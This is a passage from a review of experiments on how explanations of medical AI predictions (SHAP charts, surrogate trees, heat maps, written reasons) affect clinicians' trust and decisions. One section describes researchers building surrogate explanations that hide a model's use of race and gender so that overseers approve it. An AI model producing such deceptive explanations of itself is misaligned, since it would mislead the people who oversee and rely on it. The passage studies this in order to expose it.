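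Members of the public rated their own understanding of the Occlusion-1 text at 6.55 on average, compared with 5.62 for the SHAP chart. The Occlusion-1 chart did no better than the SHAP chart, at 5.49, so the text format seems to have made the difference. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content.

The students' ratings support this less well. The students rated their understanding of the Occlusion-1 text and chart about equally. They also trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart (p = 0.035), which suggests that content made some difference to them. The researchers did not test SHAP as text because they could not find wording that was both accurate and readable.

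A separate test showed that some of these ratings mean little. Most participants could name the most important factor on the screen, and 86 percent of the students got at least three out of four right. But when choosing from four descriptions of what the percentages meant, neither group did better than guessing for SHAP, and only the students did reliably better than guessing for Occlusion-1.

In one example case, QCancer gives a 65-year-old heavy smoker a 31.9 percent risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach. According to the Occlusion-1 text, her difficulty swallowing adds 30.8 points, her age 28.7, her indigestion 22.1, and so on. The six listed effects add up to about 108 points, more than three times the predicted risk. They overlap because her symptoms reinforce one another, and removing any of the main ones would remove most of the risk. A doctor who read the effects as shares of the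 total would badly misjudge how much each factor contributed to her risk.

Practising clinicians have similar trouble with SHAP. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts and liked the colours and the quick overview. But the labels and units confused several of them at first, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Many said the explanations matched their clinical experience, which may be part of why they liked the charts.

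The format of an explanation has also affected behaviour. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants agreed with an AI system's advice at an average rate of 0.76 when the explanation used examples and 0.63 when it showed how much each feature had contributed (p = 0.004). Agreement rates can overstate reliance, but the gap suggests that showing feature contributions is not always the most persuasive way to explain advice.

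Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

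Some of the 7.2 points probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. One extra correct answer adds five points to the score of a radiologist who follows it. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right still favoured the step-by-step version. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step version. They point out that this also removed cases in which the advice had made the most difference. The radiologists rated the three versions as about equally helpful, so their ratings did not show which was associated with the best diagnoses.

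Adding written explanations to predictions did not improve accuracy in a study of 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), accuracy improved by 25.8 percent with a prediction alone and by 17.7 percent with a prediction and a language model's explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion.

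### Why the results differ

Explanations may have more effect when the advice alone has little. In the heart-attack study, most participants ignored the bare prediction, so an explanation had plenty of room to influence them. The Vienna doctors already moved about a third of the way toward the advice without an explanation, and Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommended dose alone may have persuaded their doctors as much as anything would. The blood-product results partly fit this idea. The fullest explanation increased the weight given to the result by 0.39 among faculty, who gave the bare result the least weight, and by 0.16 among fellows, who gave it the most. But residents started at 0.51, well above the Vienna doctors, and still increased their weighting by 0.22.

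Expertise accounts for the differences between these studies less well than it first seems to. Most participants in the heart-attack study were nurses, and those less familiar with the task gave more weight to a prediction shown without an explanation. The intensive-care doctors were choosing doses of a kind they prescribe at work. This suggests that experts have less use for explanations, but in the blood-product study the most senior clinicians responded to them most. In the Vienna study, specialists and trainees gave the advice similar weight, and in Nagendran and colleagues' study, years of experience made little or no difference to how closely doctors followed the AI doses.

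Time pressure probably matters too. The Vienna experiment imposed it deliberately, and a doctor with three minutes for a chart and two survival estimates has little time left to study a graphic. Clinicians who used TREWS on real wards also said they paid little attention to its starred measurements because they lacked time. An experiment with two patients and no others waiting may overstate how closely clinicians would read an explanation at work.

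The most promising hypothesis is that explanations persuade clinicians when they include some clinical reasoning. The Vienna graphic and the AI Clinician list named measurements without saying what they implied for the patient, and neither had much effect. The heart-attack explanation added a written summary and showed which missing conditions would have changed the prediction. In the blood-product study, adding a clinical interpretation raised the weight of advice above its level with SHAP alone. This is the only one of these studies in which the same clinicians saw feature scores with and without an interpretation, and even there the scores had some effect on their own. The skin study also counts against the hypothesis, because its written explanations did not make physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did.

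A surrogate tree would fall in the middle. The path for the man on the ward gives the doctor more than a bar on a SHAP chart does, because it includes cut-offs she can check at the bedside, such as a breathing rate above 24. But it doesn't show that fast breathing, a new need for oxygen and raised lactate together suggest something worse than pain. She would have to make that connection herself, and an hour earlier she had attributed the fast breathing to pain.

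## Do clinicians accept or override according to how faithful the explanation is?

On the surgical ward, the doctor sees the network's prediction of 40 percent beside the three answers that led the tree to predict 25 percent. Those answers would look the same to her whether the tree matched the network on 99 percent of similar patients or on 60 percent. To take fidelity into account, she would need to see a figure for it on the screen and know what that figure meant for her decision.

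It isn't obvious how she should respond to a low figure. A poor match between the tree and the network means that breathing rate, oxygen and lactate explain little about how the network reached 40 percent, though the 40 percent may still be right. She should therefore judge the network by its past accuracy and the man by her own examination, as she would without the tree. If the match is good, the tree's reasons are worth checking, and they may give her grounds to doubt the prediction. For example, a prediction based on the number of nurses' checks would be less reliable once the ward was checking every patient hourly.

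Clinicians who used fidelity well would give an explanation's reasons more weight, for or against the prediction, when the explanation was faithful, and very little when it was not. They would not simply accept more predictions when fidelity was high. Most experiments relevant to whether clinicians do this used heat maps, lists of features or highlighted words, not trees.

### Doctors who saw a fidelity score

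Han and colleagues put such a figure on the screen. They recruited their 22 doctors from two Massachusetts hospitals. The medical task was to tell two conditions apart on chest X-rays: lobar pneumonia, an infection that shows as a white patch in part of the lung, and pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that shows as a darker region. The doctors and the 22 computer science students followed the same steps for each image:

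1. Classify the image without help.
2. Look at an explanation of a network's prediction, made up of a highlighted area and a fidelity score.
3. Imagine advising a company or regulator, and rate the network from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

The researchers defined the fidelity score as the share of slightly altered images on which a simple explanatory model gives the same or nearly the same output as the network. Developers usually score a local surrogate tree in much the same way. In this study the networks were imaginary, and the researchers drew the highlights by hand over either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image. They paired the highlights with fidelity scores that were either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05, and each participant saw all four combinations. The researchers told participants that each image involved a different network and that all the networks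 were 97 percent accurate.

The participants also judged images of butterflies. Both groups learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, but only the students learned to tell male monarchs from females. The doctors therefore judged one kind of image they knew from medical school, one they had just learned about and one they knew nothing about. The table gives the average change in rating when the highlighted area was relevant instead of irrelevant, and when the fidelity score was high instead of low.

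| Group and task | Relevant area, fidelity high | Relevant area, fidelity low | High fidelity, area relevant | High fidelity, area irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, chest X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Doctors, butterfly species (taught) | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Doctors, butterfly sexes (not taught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Students, chest X-rays (not taught) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

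On the X-rays, the doctors went mainly by whether the highlighted area made medical sense. When fidelity was about 0.05, they rated the network 1.11 points higher if the highlighted area was sensible than if it was odd, on a scale that spans four points. This is the hardest of their results to defend, because at that fidelity the highlighted area has almost nothing to do with how the network reached its prediction, so a sensible one is no better a reason to recommend the network than an odd one.

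The figure of 0.11 is easier to excuse. A faithful explanation that highlights an irrelevant part of the lung is evidence that the network is flawed, so in that case a high fidelity score should have lowered the doctors' ratings, if it changed them at all. A doctor who liked every network with a high score would have recommended some bad ones, though the paper treats attention to fidelity as the correct response.

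The butterfly results suggest that the doctors could use the fidelity score when they had nothing else to go on. They knew no more about the sexes of monarchs than the students knew about X-rays, and when the task was to tell the sexes apart, the fidelity score affected their ratings but the highlighted area hardly did. Once they had learned the difference between the species, they went by the area again. The students did the same with the butterflies they had learned about. Medical training doesn't seem necessary for people to rely on the highlighted area, since a lesson on butterflies was enough.

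Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment and lay people base theirs on fidelity. Their data support the claim about experts much better. All eight comparisons testing whether experts responded to alignment were statistically significant, but only one of the four testing whether lay people responded to fidelity was. The significant one came from doctors judging the sex of butterflies. Students judging X-rays hardly responded to either the area or the score.

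The researchers ran 36 tests and divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36 to allow for chance findings. The paper prints the result as 0.0001, but 0.05 ÷ 36 is about 0.0014. They probably used the larger threshold, because the paper marks results with p-values as high as 0.00077 as significant. The doctors' shift of 0.82 had a p-value of 0.0026, which misses both thresholds but would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold had it been the only test. The shift isn't small, and the fidelity score may well have mattered to doctors when the picture made sense, but the study was too small to settle it.

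The researchers counted only 17 of the 22 doctors as experts on the X-rays, because they kept only those who classified all four correctly. According to the paper, they kept only the students who got all four wrong, yet 18 of the 22 students remained. Someone guessing would get all four wrong about once in 16 attempts, so the researchers probably applied a different rule to the students.

Real surrogates also seldom score 0.05 or 0.95. The sepsis and HIV trees agreed with their networks on 81 to 93 percent of examples, and a doctor might find a score of 0.85 harder to interpret than either extreme. Nobody in the experiment had to accept or override a prediction about a patient. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats", F being the fidelity score, but the same doctor might behave differently with a patient to treat.

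### Ten clinicians and fifty local trees

The Pavia study is closer to a doctor's situation on the ward, because it used real patients' records and surrogate trees. Bergomi and colleagues asked five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine whether they agreed with predictions that patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each clinician judged ten of the 50 patients, and two clinicians judged each patient, for a total of 100 judgements. Before answering, clinicians saw the patient's record, the predictions and all three explanations (the local tree, SHAP scores and the Bayesian network).

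The researchers chose the patients so that half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong but not which ones. On average they agreed with 86 percent of the predictions, and no clinician agreed with fewer than 70 percent.

The 86 percent average means that the clinicians agreed with the prediction in 86 of the 100 judgements. Only 50 of the predictions were correct, so at least 36 of those agreements were with wrong ones. The clinicians therefore accepted at least 72 percent of the 50 wrong predictions.

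This over-reliance may be less serious than it looks, because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did with the patient during the pandemic. The hospital's decision may not have been the best one, and it may have depended on things outside the record, such as how many beds were free. The think-aloud interviews also suggested that the wrongly predicted patients were harder to classify, so some were probably borderline. Accepting a defensible prediction about a borderline patient is not the same mistake as sending home someone who plainly needs oxygen.

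The order of the patients may have raised agreement too. Each clinician saw five correct predictions and then five wrong ones, because the researchers did not want to put people off the system early. The clinicians also gave no judgement before seeing each prediction, so some of the 86 percent agreement would have happened anyway. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record decisions before and after each explanation.

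A simpler problem with the study as a test of fidelity is that the trees' fidelity hardly varied. They matched the boosted-tree model for 48 of the 50 patients, which is a good result for the trees but meant that clinicians saw a contradictory tree in only four of the 100 judgements. The paper doesn't report separately what they decided in those four. Even if they had rejected all four predictions, the reason could have been the SHAP scores, the Bayesian network or the record itself.

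The clinicians' preferences had more to do with how they work than with how faithful the explanations were. Infectious-disease specialists preferred SHAP for 72 percent of patients. Emergency clinicians preferred it for 44 percent and the trees for 36 percent. One emergency clinician liked the trees because they resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors already have in mind. A tree can therefore fit both a clinician's habits of reasoning and their knowledge of a disease, whether or not it matches the model.

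The two clinicians who thought aloud took longer to read the trees, spending more than 30 seconds on the average tree and 17 seconds on the average SHAP chart. A thesis by Orlowska, a member of the Pavia team, also found that the trees demanded more mental effort. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that this effort could encourage critical thinking and reduce over-reliance. They couldn't test this idea with their design, because everyone answered after seeing all three explanations. The interviews offer little support for it. Both clinicians generally took enough time over the wrong predictions, and the emergency doctor studied those patients' records for longer than other patients' records. Each clinician still agreed with nine of the ten predictions, and so accepted at least four of the five wrong ones.

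Clinicians' stated attitudes were also a poor guide to how often they accepted the predictions. Two of the ten had said in an earlier questionnaire that they were sceptical of AI, and both agreed with 90 percent of the predictions. The three who said they were familiar with AI agreed with 70 to 80 percent. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that sceptical clinicians will override more.

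### Experiments on lay people

Researchers have varied explanation fidelity and recorded decisions in the same experiment, but with lay people on tasks outside medicine. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked online participants to act as social media administrators and label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again after seeing a classifier's labels. The analysis covered 286 people, divided among three classifiers of different accuracy and three kinds of explanation.

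Some participants saw the four words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted, others saw random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. To check fidelity, the researchers reran the classifier on only the highlighted words in each tweet. For the most accurate classifier, the faithful words produced the original classification 98 percent of the time and the random words 74 percent. Half of the tweets were offensive, so even random words carried some information about the classification.

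These results are for the classifier with 97 percent accuracy. The last two columns show how often people changed their label to match the classifier's when they had the chance.

| Highlighted words | Average trust rating | Changed to a correct verdict | Changed to a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |

Trust ratings were the same for faithful and random highlights, but people followed the classifier more often when the highlights were faithful, whether it was right or wrong. If this pattern holds, faithful highlights make the classifier more persuasive without helping people tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

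The difference in the last column may not hold. A classifier this accurate makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had roughly one chance to follow it into an error. With about 32 people in each group, the column amounts to around eleven, five and two people. The classifier that was right 76 percent of the time gives a steadier comparison because it made three or four mistakes per person. With that classifier, people changed to a wrong verdict 12 percent of the time with faithful highlights, 13 percent with random ones and 11 percent with none. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable.

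Random highlights made participants more usefully suspicious of the less accurate classifier. When participants had first given the same wrong label as the classifier, they corrected themselves 19 percent of the time after seeing random highlights, compared with 9 percent for faithful highlights and 5 percent for none. Trust ratings were also lower with random highlights (2.2) than with faithful ones or none (2.6). People seem to have noticed that the highlights were nonsense and looked at the tweets again.

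A doctor probably couldn't do the same with a bad surrogate tree. In this experiment, the faithful explanations were usually also the plausible ones, because the words that lead a classifier to call a tweet offensive tend to be insults, while randomly chosen words often look random. The three questions in the ward's tree are plausible but unfaithful. The experiment didn't include that combination, and Papenmeier and colleagues suggest testing it in later research.

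A smaller experiment found no difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations. In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people recruited through their own social networks to predict students' grades. Participants saw SHAP and LIME charts that the researchers had edited by hand to either match each feature's true importance or depart from it substantially.

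Trust ratings did not differ significantly between faithful charts, unfaithful charts and no charts. Participants made appropriate decisions more often with either kind of chart than with none, but there was no significant difference between faithful and unfaithful charts. Wang and colleagues call the number of appropriate decisions a behavioural measure of trust, although it doesn't measure how often people followed advice. Participants also had the true importance of the features, and anyone who used it could have ignored a misleading chart. This may be why the misleading charts did so little damage.

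People made more appropriate decisions with stable LIME charts, which changed little after small changes to a student's record, than with unstable ones, though their trust ratings again showed no difference. Surrogate trees can be unstable too. A doctor can see when a tree gives different reasons for two similar patients, but not when it matches the network poorly, so she might react to an unstable tree even if she never learned its fidelity.

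Results from lay people may not carry over to doctors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations led lay participants to accept a machine's output too readily, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. The same expertise could help a doctor reject a nonsensical explanation, but it could also make a sensible one hard to doubt, as with the chest X-rays.

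### Shared reasons in melanoma diagnosis

The X-ray heat maps were designed to highlight either the right spot or one clearly away from it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) measured alignment as it occurred naturally, in a study of 116 clinicians. The clinicians had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, or ordinary moles. They first diagnosed images without the system and picked the visible features that supported each diagnosis. They then worked with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation, which listed features in words and outlined them on the image.

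The system first detects features, then diagnoses melanoma if at least two are typical of it. The listed features are therefore the actual basis for the diagnosis, unlike the answers in a surrogate tree fitted afterwards. The study was not designed to vary fidelity, so it offers evidence on whether clinicians respond to shared reasons, but not on whether they respond to faithful ones.

To measure how far the reasons overlapped, the researchers used this formula:

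overlap = 2 × features in both lists ÷ (features in the clinician's list + features in the system's list)

If a clinician picked three features and the system listed two, with one in common, the overlap would be (2 × 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.4. When clinician and system made the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087. It was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.1 for moles. For most moles, the system gave the explanation "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma, and many participants disagreed with that description.

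Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more. Clinicians' average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed with the system and 4.80 when they didn't. They may also be used to colleagues who reach the same diagnosis for different reasons. The average overlap between two clinicians viewing the same image was 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the system. An unfamiliar list of features may not have struck them as a warning sign the way a highlight on the wrong part of a lung would.

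In this study, explanations had a large effect on trust but a small effect on decisions. When the system added explanations, trust rose by about 17.5 percent on average, and agreement with its diagnoses rose from 77.1 to 79.5 percent. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose from 63 to 67.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.126). The clinicians' own accuracy hardly changed. The explanations always came in the last phase, so growing familiarity with the system could account for part of any increase.

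### What clinicians say earns their trust

Surveys and written scenarios can reach more clinicians than these experiments, but they usually ask about explanations in general. In a 2026 study, 275 Spanish health professionals responded to short written scenarios about medical AI. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on their trust, compared with 0.10 for the system's stated accuracy. This suggests that adding a readable tree to a network could increase trust more than improving the network's accuracy would, even if the tree copied the network poorly. The result doesn't show that these professionals would have trusted a faithful explanation more than an unfaithful one, because a system can be explainable without being faithfully explained.

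A smaller survey, *Towards HCXAI* by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, found almost the opposite ranking. It drew on interviews with six healthcare professionals and questionnaires from 41. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, though they consistently wanted explanations too. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents chose to take part and were concentrated in the Spanish region of Navarre.

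The two results may be compatible. People who rank factors directly may report what they think should matter, while their responses to scenarios can show what sways them. Clinical validation includes evidence that a system has worked on patients, which is harder to discount than a percentage in a scenario. People also seem to give accuracy more weight when they see it firsthand. The lay people who labelled tweets could see the classifier's mistakes, and its accuracy affected their trust more than any explanation did.

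Han and colleagues asked the doctors in their study to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Of the 21 who answered, 12 said it depended on the situation, six preferred a more accurate model that was harder to interpret, and three preferred the reverse. Several of those 12 also wanted to know how confident a model was in its prediction.

People can find an explanation useful without it changing whether they accept the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested explanations of AI advice on planning nurses' shifts, which involves no diagnosis. Most participants who engaged with the explanations found them useful, particularly when the reasons matched or extended what they knew, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted it. A few participants never noticed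 the explanations, so their decisions could not have depended on whether the explanations were faithful.

### From ratings to decisions

The strongest evidence on fidelity and clinicians comes from ratings, so it matters how well ratings predict what clinicians do. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions. Their stated trust accounted for at most 24 percent of the variation in how much they relied on the system, a correlation of about 0.5. Ratings therefore help predict reliance but leave most of the variation unexplained. Over-reliance and under-reliance both appeared among the dermatologists with the most extreme levels of trust.

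Another weakness of transparency ratings is that doctors can base them only on how the explanation looks. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares written and visual explanations in a clinical setting, includes a questionnaire item on whether it was transparent how the AI reached a diagnosis. A doctor who saw the ward's tree might strongly agree that it was, because nothing on the screen would show that the network had relied on the nurses' checks.

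The Vienna experiment on survival estimates is one of the few in which clinicians made numerical judgements with an explanation known to be false. The explanation, a graphic of random values, made little measurable difference to their estimates. The experiment did not test a graphic with real values, so we don't know whether a faithful explanation would have had more effect.

None of these studies shows that clinicians accept or override predictions according to how faithful the explanation is. The chest X-ray experiment varied fidelity but recorded only ratings of imaginary networks. The Pavia study recorded agreement with real predictions, but almost none of its trees were unfaithful. In the lay experiments, faithful explanations either made no clear difference to decisions or made participants more likely to follow a very accurate classifier, even when it was wrong. The results also don't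 show that clinicians ignore fidelity, because the doctors' response to a high score beside a sensible heat map was fairly large and only narrowly missed the corrected threshold.

There is better evidence that alignment influences clinicians' trust, though the effect was strong with hand-drawn heat maps and weak with the melanoma system's own explanations. If the X-ray ratings carry over to the ward, a doctor would trust a tree that displays breathing rate, oxygen and lactate, even with a fidelity score of 0.05 printed beside it. The doctor would probably lose trust in a tree that correctly displayed the number of nurse checks, even in the weeks before the ward changed its routine, when the checks still helped predict which patients would deteriorate.

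## When does a simple explanation make a wrong prediction more convincing?

Suppose the network is wrong about the man on the surgical ward. The switch to hourly checks pushed his score up to 40 percent, but he has nothing worse than pain. The doctor had put his risk at 10 percent, but the tree's three answers are all true of him and make 40 percent look reasonable, so she calls the intensive-care team.

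A clear and reassuring explanation can mislead the people it is supposed to help, a problem that Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) call the white-box paradox in *Painting the black box white*. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, contrasts it with the opposite failure, in which a poor explanation leads someone to reject correct advice.

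An explanation may persuade a clinician to accept a wrong prediction that she would have rejected if she had seen only the number. It may also fail to warn her about a wrong prediction that she would have accepted anyway. Removing the explanation would help the patient only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to give some clinicians the same wrong predictions without an explanation. In the Pavia study, half the predictions were wrong and overall agreement was 86 percent, but there was no such comparison group, so we can't tell whether the trees and charts contributed to that agreement.

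Most of the tests that included wrong advice explained it with heat maps or written text. The test whose explanations most resembled a surrogate tree used if-then rules, and its participants were law students.

### What a small tree leaves out

A tree with eight end points gives every patient a path, including patients for whom it copies the network's prediction badly. Suppose 100 past patients reached the same end point. The network gave 90 of them a risk of 20 percent and the other ten a risk of 70 percent, so the tree gives all 100 the average, 25 percent. Something about those ten patients raised their scores, but none of the tree's questions cover it, so they follow the same path as the other 90.

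Most of the patients the doctor meets will be like the 90 for whom the tree and the network nearly agree, so she may come to trust the tree's reasons in general. The other ten are unusual, and the network probably learned from few patients like them, so it may also make more mistakes on them. The patients for whom the tree copies the network poorly can also belong mainly to one group, such as women, even when overall fidelity is high.

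A copy can match a model's predictions while leaving out what the model uses to make them, so high fidelity doesn't remove the problem. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how law students who knew something about bail decisions respond to such copies. They built a model that predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. The model used race and gender, which the students had said it should not use.

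Each of 41 students then saw either the model's real rules or a simpler set of rules that copied it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the real rules, 9.1 percent said yes. This rose to 88 percent among those who saw a copy that left out race and gender and included factors students expected, such as previous time in jail. That copy's fidelity, the share of cases on which it agreed with the model, was 98.2 percent. Another copy included race and gender and had a fidelity of 98.9 percent, but 10 percent of the students who saw it trusted the model. Students could not have used fidelity scores to tell which copy to believe.

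Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too wide to be explained by the small sample. The students judged whether to deploy a model rather than whether to accept a prediction about one person, and the researchers were trying to mislead them. A hospital's developers could produce a similarly misleading copy by accident, as the builders of the ward's tree did when they left out the nurses' checks.

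### Familiar reasons as proof

The doctor checks the tree's three answers against the man's chart and finds them correct. This doesn't add support for the 40 percent, because she had already examined him and allowed for his fast breathing when she put his risk at 10 percent. The new information is that a network with a certain record of accuracy has given him a high score. If seeing his breathing rate on the screen raises her estimate more than that score justifies, she is counting the same finding twice.

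*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that people find it hard not to read explanations as causes. A clinician may then take a familiar reason as confirming what she already believed, or dismiss a useful model because its reasons conflict with her knowledge. *To explain or not to explain?* says that the associations behind an explanation may be accidents of the data. Both concerns apply to a tree's questions, which come from patterns in a network's scores rather than from a theory of disease.

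Cabitza and Cameli's team looked at whether heart specialists could tell good written explanations from bad ones. In Siena, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 heart tracings with help from what they believed was an AI system. It proposed the right diagnosis 70 percent of the time. A cardiologist had written the explanations and made eight of the 20 wrong or partly irrelevant. After seeing each explanation, the participants could revise their diagnosis, and they rated how clear, appropriate and useful the explanation was.

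Readers who rated the explanations more highly ended with more trust in such systems (a correlation of 0.71) and changed their diagnoses more often (0.57). Overall, readers did not rate correct explanations significantly higher than wrong ones, or change their diagnoses significantly more often after seeing correct ones. Both measures were somewhat higher for correct explanations, however, and with only 20 tracings the study could have missed a moderate effect. The study also only weakly supports the paradox, because high ratings were associated with more changes from wrong to right diagnoses, while their association with changes from right to wrong was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

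### Medical students with and without reasons

*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, compared advice given with and without reasons, which the Siena and Pavia studies did not do. In the experiment, 257 senior medical students in China each read 15 written cases with five possible diagnoses per case. They divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, now an old model, and divided the points again. They earned more for accurate answers. Some students also saw clinical reasons for the advice, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white-cell count.

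GPT-4o was right in about 73 percent of cases. The table shows the average probability that students gave the correct diagnosis after seeing its advice.

| Advice | Without reasons | With reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Giving students reasons made right advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful, so this direct test showed the white-box paradox. Over all cases, students did about 3.3 points better with reasons, because most of the advice was right. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the two effects, though not their direction. Its text reports that reasons added 6.0 points to the benefit of right advice and 4.4 points to the harm of wrong advice, while its abstract reports 4.3 and 4.6, which would make the overall gain only about 2 points.

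Wrong advice could do the most harm to students whose first diagnosis was right. At first, they assigned the correct diagnosis 79.9 percent on average. That fell to 35.7 percent after wrong advice without reasons and to 21.3 percent after wrong advice with reasons. The advice alone lowered the average about three times as much as adding reasons did.

Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate GPT-4o would need to be to justify each student's shift. If a student gives a diagnosis a probability p, and a system with accuracy a then recommends it, the new probability should be:

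new probability = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a) ÷ 4)

The 4 accounts for the four other diagnoses that a wrong recommendation could name. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis a 10 percent probability, and then the system recommends it. If she knows the system is 73 percent accurate, she should raise her estimate to about 55 percent. If she raises it to 63 percent, she is treating the system as about 79 percent accurate.

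That was in fact the average for wrong advice with reasons, compared with 76 percent for wrong advice without them. For right advice, the averages were 88 percent with reasons and 84 without. The paper treats any figure above 73 percent, GPT-4o's accuracy, as over-reliance. That seems too strict, because 73 percent is an average over easy and hard cases, and a student who recognises an easy case has good grounds to trust the advice more. It matters more whether the reasons helped students tell right advice from wrong, and they hardly did. They raised trust in both, and the gap between the two averages grew only from 8 percentage points to 9.

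Showing GPT-4o's uncertainty did not solve the problem. Some students saw a single diagnosis and others saw a list of probabilities. When the advice was wrong, students lost 3.1 points if reasons were added to the single diagnosis and 6.6 points if they were added to the probabilities, although the difference between those two losses could be due to chance.

### Does expertise protect clinicians?

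In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), written explanations did not make 153 primary care physicians more accurate. The study also tested 623 members of the public, and its main finding concerns the contrast between the two groups. Each member of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, of which the AI model classified ten correctly and two incorrectly.

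The table shows how much the lay participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they had help from the model.

| What they saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanation formats that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong, and text had the largest effect in both cases. In one case, the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text matched the mole's shape, colour and border to the standard warning signs. The signs cited in the texts were rarely made up, but they were often only partly present or hard to see, so a lay reader would have struggled to dispute the explanation.

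Wrong predictions made little difference to the physicians' accuracy in any format. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that Xu attributes this to the fact that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

This may be right, but the physicians' results don't establish it. Their task was much harder because they had to name the condition themselves, and without help their first choice was correct only 11.5 percent of the time, so bad advice could lower their accuracy only slightly. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one would have followed bad advice without changing her score.

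To allow for the difference in difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted anyone who got nothing right when the model was wrong as deferential, and found more such people among the students. But someone who can't recognise the conditions will be counted as deferential whether or not they defer to the model, so the measure partly reflects skill.

The physicians' resistance may also depend on forming an opinion first. When they saw the model's diagnosis and the text before giving their own diagnosis, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they answered first. The study split the physicians among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so the difference is three or four people.

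### Explanations that should expose a faulty model

Developers often hope that an explanation will protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. This works only if the clinician looks at the explanation, understands it, recognises that it is a bad reason for the prediction, and then gives the prediction less weight.

Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues ran the largest test of this hope, a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from deliberately biased models. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps on the chest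 X-rays.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of age. Sjoding told Axios that another linked excess weight with heart failure, and that its heat map highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI |
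|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
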